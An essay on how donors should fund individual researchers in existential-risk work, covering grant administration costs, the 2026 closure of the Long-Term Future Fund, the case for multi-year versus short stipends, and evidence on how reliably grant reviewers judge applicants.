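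| $10,000 | 200 | 15% |
| $60,000 | 33 | 2.5% |
| $1 million | 2 | 0.15% |

A funder would need 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, to give away $1 million in grants of $10,000. A single grant of $1 million would take half a week. In practice, the funder would probably examine the larger grant more closely, but even 100 hours of work would cost 0.75 per cent of the grant.

By one count, the median AI safety grant in 2022 was $239,000 at Open Philanthropy and $19,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund. If each took 20 hours to administer, that would cost about 0.6 per cent of the larger grant and 8 per cent of the smaller one. A small grant can still be the better use of money if the recipient is much better than average, because an 8 per cent cost is small by comparison.

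The hours also fall with practice. A foundation that pays $3,500 for approval and then makes one $60,000 stipend adds nearly 6 per cent to its cost, but over 100 stipends the fee comes to $35 each. Standard agreements likewise save more time when they are reused for many grants. At 20 hours each, BlueDot Impact's 1,276 small grants would have taken nearly 13 working years. It made almost all of them within ten months, so its staff presumably spend far less time on most of them. A donor who wants to fund one or two people will usually do better to use an organisation that already makes such grants than to set up the process alone.

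### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in grants to individuals, and its legal host had to deal with the consequences. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, announced with Zach Robinson and Oscar Howie in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism would merge, with a target date of July 1, 2025. The centre would then be answerable for any grant that went wrong.

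In August 2026 Parikh wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and the other current managers had decided to step back. He said that most of the fund's grants had caused the centre no legal difficulty, but many of those he was most excited about went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy. These grants were legally complex. A US charity, for example, can lobby only within limits, and if it funds a company it must make sure that the money serves a charitable purpose and doesn't simply enrich the owners. Parikh also wrote that some grants threatened the centre's reputation.

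Many of these grants took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the centre. Parikh found that he increasingly chose which grants to consider based on what the centre could handle. Staff hours don't fully measure this burden, because a funder may spend no time on a promising applicant it avoids for legal reasons.

Legal difficulties were only one of his reasons, and he described his objection as a preference. He thought the centre's caution was reasonable. Other funders now funded much of the same work, and he and his colleagues had other projects they considered more valuable than making grants. He also doubted that spending more hours assessing applications was the best way to help the field spend the billions of dollars it expects from employees of AI companies. He thought it was more important for people to notice neglected ideas and act on them, which he believed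 full-time grantmakers were poorly placed to do.

Parikh stressed that other managers might disagree with parts of his account. The fund doesn't seem to have closed for lack of money, since it still had about $3.7 million, roughly three times what it gave in 2025.

The managers assigned about $2.8 million of this to existing applicants and other projects within the fund's remit. Much of it went through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform started by Oliver Habryka, one of the managers. Lightcone waived its 5 per cent fees on the money. A reader of the announcement welcomed the waiver but pointed out that in such a small field, many recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them, a conflict of interest that the waiver doesn't remove.

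The other $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant. Parikh preferred a new name so that the new team would build its own reputation. He planned to stay on as an adviser.

The new fund, which EA Funds launched on August 11, 2026, intends to keep funding individuals, who still won't need an introduction to apply. It can also still make grants to companies and for policy-related work, and EA Funds and the centre are working on better procedures for these grants. The legal rules haven't changed, so the new team will face many of the same difficulties, but full-time staff may deal with them faster than managers who fitted grantmaking around other jobs. EA Funds has promised a first report on the fund's grants and performance before the end of 2026.

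## Multi-year stipends compared with short grants

A donor who has decided how to pay Marta must also decide for how long. With $180,000, the donor could promise her three years of sewage research at $60,000 a year, or fund one year and review her work before deciding whether to fund the next. One long grant might save 30 hours of administration compared with three short ones, worth only $2,250 at $75 an hour. That saving matters much less than how the length of the grant changes her work and how much the donor can learn from a single year of it.

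### Rewards for late success

The main theoretical case for long grants comes from the economics of innovation. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, modelled a worker who can use a familiar method or try a new one that may be better. He had managers and company researchers in mind, but the reasoning applies to anyone whose work someone else funds.

The worker has two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. The familiar method succeeds with a known probability *p*. The new method's probability of success is unknown. Its initial estimate, *q*, is lower than *p*, but one success would raise the estimate to *s*, which is higher than *p*. A worker who explores tries the new method first, keeps it if it succeeds, and returns to the familiar one if it fails. On average she has *q* + *qs* + (1 − *q*)*p* successes, compared with 2*p* if she always uses the familiar method. Exploring is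 therefore better when *q* is greater than *p*/(1 + *s* − *p*).

Suppose Marta's usual method of finding viruses in sewage has a 50 per cent chance of working each year. A new method has a 45 per cent chance of working in its first year and, if it does, a 75 per cent chance in its second. If she tries the new method and goes back to the usual one if it fails, she averages 1.06 successes over two years, compared with one if she uses the usual method in both. If she had only one year, she would do better with the usual method, because she would have no second year to use what she had learned.

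Manso then adds an employer who can see the worker's results but not which method she used, or whether she worked at all. The cheapest way to make her explore is to pay nothing for success in the first period, since a reward for early success would push her towards the familiar method. The employer pays her if she succeeds twice, or if she fails first and then succeeds. A worker who fails and then succeeds can therefore earn more than one who succeeds and then fails, although each has one success.

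Sometimes the employer should even pay for an early failure, because it can be a better sign than two successes that someone tried something new. In Marta's case, two successes in a row are the better sign, because exploring makes them 35 per cent more likely and an early failure only 10 per cent more likely. Early failure can be the better sign in a field where the familiar method usually works. Suppose that method succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while the new one succeeds 70 per cent of the time at first and 95 per cent after one success. Exploring then makes an early failure 50 per cent more likely but two successes only 4 per cent more likely. Punishing failure in such a field would discourage exploration especially strongly.

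Manso shows that a series of short contracts does as well as a long one for routine work, but costs the employer more when the worker is exploring a new method. If the new method takes enough extra effort, short contracts don't work, because paying for success in the first period encourages the worker to use the familiar method, and paying for failure encourages them to do nothing. The employer has to commit in advance to judging the worker later. Academic tenure is one of Manso's examples of such a commitment.

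In the model, donors still have reason to stay involved after making a grant. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness as well as exploration, so whether it helps depends on which temptation is stronger. Workers who explore also need feedback so that they know when to abandon a failing method. Marta would probably do better with three years of funding and regular criticism than with three years of funding alone.

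In a laboratory experiment, Ederer and Manso found that people who were paid for later success and not penalised for early failure explored more, and were more likely to discover a new strategy, than people on a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. A stipend is much like a fixed wage, because it doesn't rise if the research succeeds. A long stipend protects Marta from the consequences of early failure, but any reward for late success has to come from somewhere else, such as her next grant or a job. In existential-risk work, the people who decide on that grant or job may not be able to recognise success even after three years.

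### Financial pressure

Ben Hoffman, a writer who once worked for GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, has a different reason for giving people more security. In the exchange that Bensinger published, Hoffman said he expects people who don't feel they have any slack, meaning spare money and time, to be "destroying value" when they do sufficiently high-level intellectual work. He thinks giving them slack helps for the same reason that real academic tenure was a good idea.

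Bensinger's milder version is that someone short of money can't take three months off to think about which project to start, even if she is already highly motivated to do good. This is easier to believe than Hoffman's claim that her work would be worse than nothing, and it still gives a donor a reason to pay her.

Hoffman and Manso would give different advice about some researchers. A researcher with a rich husband would have plenty of slack, but she might still avoid risky projects if she cared about winning her next grant. A researcher with a three-year stipend and large debts would have time to recover from a failed project, but she might still feel too pressed to think well. Lengthening a stipend addresses the reluctance to take risks, which is Manso's concern, more directly than the lack of slack, which is Hoffman's.

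Hoffman offered no data. His claim is also hard to test because it concerns how much slack people think they have, and one can explain almost any bad decision by supposing the person felt pressed. Still, if he is even partly right, the last months of a short stipend are a bad time to plan research. Marta would have to choose her next problem just as she started to worry about rent.

### Evidence from biomedical research

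The best-known evidence for longer and freer awards comes from science funding, not from existential-risk work. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third, had strong results within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. He later wrote that if the project had gone badly, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly.

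Capecchi took the risk anyway, but other scientists in his position may have followed the advice. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares NIH-funded scientists with investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research, to test whether different funding terms encourage more such risks. A standard NIH grant pays for a described project for three to five years, and renewal reviews are often unforgiving. Howard Hughes chooses people instead of projects, usually appoints them for five years, and lets them change direction. If it decides not to renew an appointment, it keeps paying for two more years while the scientist looks for other money.

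The Howard Hughes Medical Institute is also lenient at first. It ended 15.5 per cent of appointments at the first review and 28 per cent of the remainder at the second. Scientists who had achieved more were significantly more likely to pass the second review, but not the first. This is close to the best policy in Manso's model.

The study followed 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995. Because Howard Hughes picks people who are already very successful, Azoulay and his co-authors compared them with scientists in similar fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They started with 393 prize winners, then excluded anyone in either group who had no good counterpart in the other, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators in important early papers, NIH funding, career age and other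 characteristics. Their preferred estimates compare how each group's output changed after the appointments.

On those estimates, a Howard Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 per cent, the number in the most-cited 5 per cent by 55 per cent, and the number in the top 1 per cent by 97 per cent. The investigators also moved into new subjects more often, judging by the keywords on their papers. The two groups performed about equally well for the first three years, so a funder who judged them in that period would have seen no benefit. The investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years.

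The investigators also had more failures, publishing 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than anything they had published before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as evidence that the investigators took bigger risks, and weren't simply stars who would have done as well without the appointment. But someone who publishes 39 per cent more papers will tend to have more failures even if she takes no extra risks. The two percentages come from different statistical methods, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the increase in failures looks roughly proportional to the increase in papers. The near doubling in the most-cited papers is harder to explain by volume alone.

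Selection may still explain part of the gap. Universities nominate candidates, and a panel of eminent scientists studies their plans. The panel may recognise people who are about to do something original before it shows in their publications, and adjusting for past papers can't remove that advantage. The authors accept that they can't rule out selection as the whole explanation, but they think it's unlikely, because similar panels had chosen the comparison group and the two groups' earlier work was about equally novel.

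Even if the appointments caused the whole improvement, the study can't show how much of it came from the longer funding period. Investigators also received more money, better feedback and freedom to change their plans. Per dollar, they published no more papers than scientists funded by the NIH. They ran established university laboratories with 10 to 25 students and staff, and could expect to stay in science if Howard Hughes dropped them. A new researcher living on a stipend has much less to fall back on.

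### What professors would do with more time

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, used hypothetical grants to isolate the effect of a grant's length. They asked 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities to imagine receiving a grant of randomly chosen size and duration, between $100,000 and $2 million over two to ten years. The professors then picked the two most important of five changes the grant could let them make, such as taking on riskier projects, working faster or making their results more reliable.

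Overall, 36 per cent of professors chose working faster, and doubling the grant's duration lowered that share by about four percentage points. Doubling the duration had no clear effect on willingness to take risks on average, but it raised willingness by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among those without tenure.

A junior professor may have to choose safe projects whatever her funder says, because her university will judge her on its own timetable. Someone on a stipend is in much the same position if she hopes to get a job afterwards. A donor can give her three years of funding and promise not to penalise failure, but employers may still count it against her.

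Myers and Tham also asked professors how much money they would give up for a longer grant. The average was only about $57,000 for each additional year, or 7 per cent of a grant of roughly $780,000. This doesn't show that researchers are indifferent to security, because a longer grant in these questions meant the same money or less, spread over more years, and the professors already had salaries averaging $157,000. Marta lives on her stipend and can't stretch one year's money over three. A multi-year stipend would pay her for each extra year, so a donor can learn little from the survey about how much she would value one.

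The answers are also hypothetical, and professors might take fewer risks with a real grant than they say they would. Only about 3 per cent of those invited completed the survey, though their funding and publication records were similar to those of the professors who didn't. Even if the answers are accurate, changes of the size that funders normally consider would shift the share choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that the length and size of a grant probably matter more for who applies than for how the winners work.

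In 2015 the NIH's institute for general medical sciences introduced the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA), which offers somewhat less funding but for longer and with more flexibility. Myers and Tham estimate that the awards lasted about 30 per cent longer than the researchers' usual funding and paid 10 to 20 per cent less in total. Some scientists welcomed the stability, while others feared they would have to lay off staff. These first reactions don't show whether the research improved. Based on their survey, Myers and Tham would expect the change in terms to alter researchers' choice of strategy by only about one percentage point.

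### How short grants work in existential risk

Individuals in existential-risk work have usually received short grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's stipends mostly lasted three to 12 months. Longer commitments have been more common for organisations. Coefficient Giving, for example, awarded BlueDot Impact three years of general support, so BlueDot's staff may be able to plan further ahead than many of the people they fund.

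In a question-and-answer session, one manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) said that many grants to individuals paid for a career change or a one-off project, so he didn't expect the fund to renew most of them. It would renew a grant if the recipient was making strong progress and working independently was still their best option, as it had just done for Robert Miles and Joe Collman, both first funded in 2019. Applicants for renewal faced a higher bar because the fund was willing to back projects that would probably fail, but didn't want to keep funding ones that clearly had.

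That policy accepts the risk of failure when someone first applies, but the fund may still turn her down when she reapplies after a failed project. In Manso's model, a worker whose new method fails keeps her job and goes back to the familiar method. A fund can do the same by dropping a failed project and continuing to pay the person for other work. If it drops the person too, its grantees have good reason to avoid projects that might fail within a year.

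The person who raised the subject worried that grantees would run out of money and return to "safe" work at universities or established organisations. One manager shared the worry and admitted that the fund had no good solution. He was trying to predict which projects other funders would support in the long run, and to help those projects reach that point. The fund sometimes passed applications on to other donors, with the applicants' permission, but it had no systematic way of helping grantees find their next grant.

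Another manager shared the common view that most people do better work in an organisation. Before funding someone to work independently for long, he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit them.

Short grants also suited the fund's budget. In 2020, giving three organisations $500,000 a year each would have used up almost all of its money. The same $1.5 million would pay for 25 stipends of $60,000. With one-year stipends, the fund could take on 25 new people each year, compared with about eight if every stipend lasted three years. One manager guessed that with $1 billion he would give the 20 people doing the best work at least $10 million each. His answer suggests that long awards were scarce partly because money was limited.

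An informal promise of renewal is a poor substitute for a long grant. A researcher who took a one-year stipend from the fund in 2024, hoping that good work would earn her another, would have reapplied in 2025. That year the fund gave away at most a quarter of what it gave in 2024, for reasons unrelated to the quality of her work. Her second year would have been secure only if the fund had set aside the money for it at the start.

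Short grants also use up research time. Suppose Marta needs the last two months of each stipend to apply for jobs and further grants. A six-month stipend leaves her four months for research, a one-year stipend leaves ten, and a three-year stipend leaves 34. At $5,000 a month, a donor pays $7,500 for each month of research on the six-month stipend, $6,000 on the one-year stipend and about $5,300 on the three-year stipend. Professors in the survey by Myers and Tham also spent 9 per cent of their time raising money, but most professors would still have a salary if they failed to raise any.

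Marta's job search can affect her research long before those last two months. The fund's managers saw a stipend as a way for someone employers considered risky to build a portfolio. This helps people who would otherwise never get an interview, but building a portfolio also rewards work that looks finished by the time they apply. If Marta's stipend ends in December and she starts applying in October, testing a known method on a new city will give her more to show than a half-built method that might replace it.

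### What a one-year review can detect

Suppose 100 people receive one-year stipends, and 30 of them are strong researchers who would produce valuable work if they had longer. After a year, reviewers renew funding for 80 per cent of the strong researchers who chose safe projects, but only 40 per cent of those who chose exploratory ones, which have less to show so soon. They also renew funding for 30 per cent of the weak researchers, whichever kind of project they chose. These percentages are invented to illustrate how much renewal can depend on the type of project.

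If everyone works on safe projects, 24 strong and 21 weak researchers pass. Strong researchers then make up about 53 per cent of those who continue, up from 30 per cent at the start, so the donor has learned a good deal about who is strong.

If everyone works on exploratory projects, 12 strong and 21 weak researchers pass the review. Strong researchers make up 36 per cent of those who pass and 27 per cent of the 67 who fail, compared with 30 per cent of the original group. The donor therefore learns very little from the results, but the review has removed 18 of the 30 strong researchers.

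Weak researchers may also find it harder to pass with an exploratory project. If only 15 per cent of them passed, about 53 per cent of those passing would be strong, the same share as with safe projects. The donor might conclude from that figure that the review was working well, even though it had dropped 60 per cent of the strong researchers. To notice the mistake, the donor would have to find out what happened to the people it stopped funding.

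Researchers who understand the odds will adapt before the review can remove them. A strong researcher can double her chance of another year's funding by choosing a safe project. If most strong researchers do this, the review will appear accurate and the people who pass will mostly have earned it, but the donor will fund very little exploration. A researcher who cares much more about her exploratory idea than about her next grant may pursue the idea anyway, as Capecchi did.

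### The case for funding in stages

A donor can usually learn more from a year of someone's work than from an application, though less so when the research is exploratory. Short grants also give the donor a reason to review that work. The Long-Term Future Fund required progress reports from all grantees, but it examined their past work in detail mainly when they applied for renewal. A donor who pays for three years at once may never carry out that review.

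Stopping early also frees money for other people. With $1.8 million, a donor can fund ten people for three years each or 30 people for one year. If 2 per cent of candidates are exceptional, the chance of including at least one is 18 per cent among ten people and 45 per cent among 30. This is a large advantage if a few people produce most of the value, but the donor still has to recognise the exceptional person after a year and find the money to continue funding her.

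Short grants may also help people with short track records. A donor who must commit $180,000 for three years will probably want strong references and a good record. The same donor might risk $60,000 for one year, or $15,000 for three months, on someone who has neither. If every stipend lasted three years, some of the people who now get a short grant would get nothing.

Whether funding people in stages saves money depends on the review. The table continues the example of 100 people at $60,000 a year each. It compares funding everyone for three years with funding everyone for one year and then funding only those who pass the review for two more.

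| | Total cost | Strong researchers funded for all three years | Cost for each of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years for everyone | $18.0 million | 30 | $600,000 |
| One-year review, safe projects | $11.4 million | 24 | $475,000 |
| One-year review, exploratory projects | $10.0 million | 12 | $830,000 |
| Lenient one-year review, exploratory projects | $15.1 million | 27 | $560,000 |

The review cuts the cost of each strong researcher by about a fifth for safe projects. For exploratory projects it raises the cost by more than a third, because the donor drops so many strong researchers after paying for their first year. If reviewers pass 30 per cent of weak researchers, they have to pass at least 59 per cent of strong ones for the review to be worthwhile. The calculation leaves out anything that dropped researchers achieve in their first year, so it somewhat understates the benefits of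 staged funding.

Holding the review after two years instead of one doesn't make it worthwhile. Even if the reviewers could then pass 80 per cent of the strong exploratory researchers, each would cost about $610,000, because the donor would already have paid everyone for two-thirds of the award period. Waiting makes more sense when the award might last five years or more, as awards usually do at Howard Hughes.

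The last row of the table describes reviewers who stop only people who have clearly done little. They pass 90 per cent of the strong researchers and 70 per cent of the weak ones, which costs less for each strong researcher kept than funding everyone for three years. The donor could also give six months' paid notice to the 24 people who fail, a shorter version of what Howard Hughes does. That would add $720,000 and bring the cost to about $587,000 for each strong researcher kept, still slightly cheaper than having no review. It would also give people some of the slack that Hoffman wants, since nobody would lose their income the month after failing.

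A lenient review only works if researchers know about it before they choose their projects. The donor should tell Marta at the start what would end her funding, such as doing almost no work, and what wouldn't, such as an honest attempt at a method that detected nothing. Writing this down takes some effort. One of the fund's managers said a useful set of forecasts for his own work usually took him at least five to ten hours to produce. Ten hours at $75 an hour is $750, little compared with the $120,000 that depends on the decision.

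Staged funding is most useful when the donor knows least about the applicants. If 70 of the 100 people were strong, a one-year review of safe projects would cut the cost per strong researcher by only about 4 per cent, and a strict review of exploratory projects would raise it by 45 per cent. A donor might therefore offer newcomers one year of funding with a lenient review, and give three years at once to someone who has already done good independent work and wants to try something that may fail. Howard Hughes likewise gives its long appointments to scientists who already have at least one important success of their own.

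## Why it is hard to tell which people to fund

A donor who offers newcomers one year of funding and proven researchers three still has to decide which newcomers to fund. Suppose one applicant is Marta, whom he has never met. Her application lists a microbiology degree and includes some tidy code and a four-page plan for finding engineered viruses in sewage. None of this shows how she would spend a year working independently, because she has never done so.

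### What evaluators have to go on

When applicants have no track record, evaluators, who assess them and recommend or decide grants, often look at who else is involved. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give mathematics olympiad medallists copies of a Harry Potter fan fiction that teaches scientific reasoning. Oliver Habryka, who wrote the case for the grant, didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of his team, which he called the weakest link in the argument. He recommended the grant anyway because two groups that had run similar projects were coordinating with the team, and because little could go wrong. That reasoning works for handing out books but is weaker for a year of research, which depends much more on the person doing it.

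Evidence from science funding suggests that evaluators agree more about an applicant's past work than about their ideas. Researchers measure this agreement with reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between applicants rather than noise. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* analyses a competition in which first-stage scores had a reliability of 0.50 for productivity and 0.35 for vision. Marta has produced almost nothing yet, so her evaluator has to rely mostly on her vision.

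Results take years to arrive, and some never become public. Marta might publish a paper 18 months after her stipend ends, and a city might adopt her method three years after that. If she wrote a confidential memo for a health ministry instead, the donor might never learn whether anyone read it. Some grants are also private. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 11 per cent of the money the Long-Term Future Fund recommended went to grants it didn't report publicly. One manager suspected that some recipients, especially those early in their careers, didn't want to be publicly associated with effective altruism or existential risk. Outsiders can't check how those grants turned out, and the fund's own retrospective checks had barely started by 2023.

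Evaluators also disagree about which research helps at all. In 2019 Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on "impact measures", which aim to limit how much an AI system changes its surroundings. Habryka thought this work very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of AI alignment, and various researchers he had spoken to agreed. But he admired Turner for teaching himself the mathematics from textbooks, asking for criticism early and quickly producing new results. Other researchers he trusted were excited about the work, and he said he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant otherwise.

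Four years later, Habryka still wasn't excited by the research directions Turner chose, but he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years. An evaluator who cared mainly about research direction would have rejected Turner in 2019. Another interview with Turner wouldn't have resolved the disagreement, because it was about AI rather than about him.

Sometimes the evaluator can't follow the work. The fund gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to cover half of her stipend for two years of highly mathematical research on alignment. Habryka had read relatively little of it and hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him simply. He relied instead on good references and on the understanding she showed in online discussions.

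If a few people produce most of the value, most of the people recommended by even a good evaluator will not be among them. Suppose two applicants in 100 are exceptional, and an evaluator recommends 70 per cent of the exceptional ones and 20 per cent of the others. On average she recommends 21 people, of whom 1.4 are exceptional, or one in 15. At $60,000 each, the donor pays $900,000 for each exceptional person, compared with $3 million if he funded all 100. By following her recommendations he funds more than three times as many exceptional people per dollar, but he will probably be disappointed with nearly everyone he funds.

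### When a mistake does harm

Most failed grants waste only money, but some cause harm. If Marta published a paper on which engineered viruses her tests miss, an attacker could use it to avoid detection. A clumsy advocate can put officials off a good policy for years. Habryka worried that, without support from other researchers, the grant to Turner might have drawn attention away from better approaches and diluted the field with dubious assumptions.

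A few harmful grants can cancel out the good done by many others. Suppose that out of 100 grants, 20 do ten units of good each, 75 do nothing and five do 30 units of harm each. The net result is 50 units of good. If seven grants do harm instead of five, the net result is ten units of harm, and donors could not tell from application forms which situation they were in. A check that caught all seven harmful grants would be worth having even if it also blocked five good ones, because the remaining 15 would do 150 units of good.

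Evaluators may disagree as much about whether a grant would do harm as about how promising it is. Caleb Parikh said that quite a few grants that looked marginal to some people looked "pretty negative" to others, particularly the more experienced managers. If he is right, an inexperienced evaluator may approve projects that a colleague would consider harmful, not just slightly worse ones.

Having several funders makes this worse, because a harmful project needs only one of them to approve it. If five funders each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A donor considering research on dangerous viruses should therefore want to know who has already turned it down, and why. The donor can be less cautious about a project like Yagudin's, where the worst likely outcome is that a few hundred books go unread.

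### Whether people or organisations are easier to judge

Some supporters of funding individuals think less than an hour with someone is enough to get a good idea of how promising they are. They think it takes longer to judge an organisation when nobody can measure its results.

Conversation influences some grants. In the same 2019 round, Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 for each of three independent researchers, in each case partly because he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. His judgements were based on more than a single hour of conversation. He had founded a company with one of the three, and he expected researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, to assess the work that resulted.

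Critics reply that picking exceptional individuals is difficult and error-prone, especially for donors who spend less than five hours a week on their giving and donate less than $200,000 a year. These donors can more easily list organisations and choose one that is likely enough to be effective.

The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. An acceptable organisation is easier to find than an exceptional person, but acceptable people aren't especially hard to find either, and an exceptional organisation can be as hard to spot in its first months as Timaeus was.

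A former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said the fund was more likely to support individuals because new organisations with large budgets took particularly long to assess. This is some evidence that individuals are quicker to judge, but the size of the requests may also explain the difference. New organisations usually ask for more money, and a sensible evaluator would spend longer on a request for $500,000 than on one for $40,000, whoever sent it. Established organisations may be easier to assess than new organisations or new researchers because evaluators can consult their accounts, publications and former staff.

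Research on hiring has generally found that structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale, predict job performance better than informal conversations. This gives some reason to doubt the one-hour conversation, which donors often conduct informally. An informal conversation favours people who talk well about research, and some of them will do research badly. MATS's interviewees thought that even a three-month fellowship often can't show who works well without close supervision. If they are right, an hour is unlikely to be enough.

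Interviewers can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. A donor sees some of the people he funds succeed, but he rarely learns what happened to those he turned away. They might have succeeded just as often, in which case his interviews did not help him choose.

To settle the dispute, a funder could ask the same evaluators to score both people and organisations, spending equal time on each, and to predict specific results before anyone received money. The funder would then follow everyone for several years, including those it turned down. If the correlation between scores and later results were 0.4 for people and 0.2 for organisations, the funder would need about 325 of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and 325 is a lot of organisations for a small field. The funder would also need a measure of success that was fair to both, which existential-risk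 donors don't have.

### How much reviewers agree

Science funders have studied their evaluators much more closely than existential-risk donors have. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers showed no agreement about the applications' quality in either their scores or their written comments. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on its reviewers than on the research it proposed.

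The reviewers might have agreed much more if the set had included some hopeless applications. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had eventually funded every application in the set, some immediately and the others after revisions. The reviewers were therefore trying to separate excellent applications from good ones.

Reviewers' scores become less reliable when applicants are closer in quality, a problem statisticians call restricted range. Suppose applicants' true quality and the noise in each reviewer's score both have a standard deviation of ten points. Reliability is the variance in quality divided by the total variance, or 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. If a first screening removes the weak applicants and halves the standard deviation of quality to five points, reliability falls to 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, even though the reviewers are as accurate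 as before.

Something like this may have happened in the two-stage competition, where the overall reliability of ratings was 0.54 in the first stage and 0.25 in the second. Only 34.7 per cent of applicants reached the second stage. Reviewers also assessed mainly the person in the first stage and the project in the second, so the drop could mean that people are easier to judge than projects. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, because reviewers didn't score the projects of applicants rejected in the first stage.

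Reviewers agree more often about whom to reject than about whom to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* applied a hypothetical funding threshold to scores from pairs of reviewers. Both scores fell on the same side of the threshold for 81 to 82 per cent of the weaker applications, but for only 33 to 35 per cent of the best. The two scores differed more for the weaker applications, but those applications covered a larger part of the scale, and if one reviewer rates a proposal "fair" and the other "deficient", both will reject it.

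The largest of these studies of agreement, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. It estimated that a single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised this to 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

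Differences in reviewers' general strictness seem to explain little of their disagreement. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that one of Pier's team was surprised by how differently reviewers turned the same number of weaknesses into a score. But when Hesselberg and colleagues corrected for each reviewer's general strictness, disagreement fell by only about 1.5 per cent. Most of it came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. A donor therefore can't fix the problem just by adjusting the strictest evaluator's scores.

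Disagreement was about 15 per cent higher among reviewers whom the Norwegian funders had chosen for their expertise than among other reviewers, perhaps because the experts noticed more to argue about or received the most complex applications. In-depth reviews reduced disagreement by about 6 per cent.

Close agreement can also be misleading. One Norwegian foundation, Dam, had both the smallest gaps between reviewers' scores and the lowest reliability, because its reviewers gave nearly everyone similar marks. This may help explain an apparent exception, the very high agreement that *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found among reviewers of applications to a European Union research programme. The paper suggests that the high quality of the applications may be part of the reason. If almost all of them were good, reviewers could give similar scores without being able to tell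 which was best.

Discussion does not necessarily make grant reviews more reliable. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels was 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, no better than chance.

Restricted range can't explain all of this. In another experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH applications, half of which the NIH had turned down. Their agreement was still low on every criterion. All 48 may have been serious proposals from trained scientists, whereas a fund that accepts applications from anyone will receive some that are plainly hopeless. Its reviewers should find it easier to agree on the first cuts, but they will have the same trouble as the NIH's reviewers with applicants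 near the threshold.

### How well scores predict results

Reviewers could agree and all be wrong, so a donor also needs to know whether their scores predict anything. The best evidence again comes from the NIH. Two economists examined 137,215 grants it funded between 1980 and 2008. Each had a percentile score ranking it against the other applications the same committee reviewed that year, with lower scores being better. The economists left out rejected applicants because a grant itself helps its recipient publish, so comparing the two groups would have mixed up the effect of the money with the skill of the reviewers.

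Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* reports that research that reviewers scored ten points worse was about 19 per cent less likely to lead to a high-impact publication and 14 per cent less likely to lead to a patent. Lars Lefgren, an economist who commented on the findings, said they suggest that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

The reviewers' scores reflected more than the applicants' reputations. Among grants from the same committee and year, a score about ten points worse went with 19.6 per cent fewer citations. When the economists also adjusted for the applicant's publications, previous grants, university and other characteristics, the gap was still 14.8 per cent, so about three-quarters of the relationship came from something these facts didn't capture. That is mildly encouraging for a donor judging someone like Marta, who has almost no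 publications, though nearly all of these scientists had much longer track records than she does.

A later reanalysis of the same data was less encouraging. Among the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, it found that scores predicted productivity poorly. By then the NIH was funding only about the top 10 per cent of applications, so reviewers had to make fine distinctions among applications that had all scored well, for which the scores were least helpful.

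The two findings are compatible. They differ partly because the reanalysis left out the worst-scoring grants, where a poor score was most likely to reveal a real problem. The rest of the difference arises because one finding is about averages and the other is about individual grants. The median grant produced 116 citations, but the mean was 291 because a few grants did extremely well. With outcomes this uneven, a 15 per cent difference in averages is hard to see when comparing two grants. If citations follow a lognormal distribution, a standard shape for such skewed data, then of two grants scored ten points apart, the better-scoring one would get more citations only about 53 per cent of the time. The figure would be somewhat higher for two grants of the same age in the same field.

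A 15 per cent difference is useful to the NIH, which spends billions of dollars a year on grants, but a donor choosing between two applicants would have only a 53 per cent chance of picking the better one, barely better than tossing a coin. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* quotes a review of the research which concludes that peer review is "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

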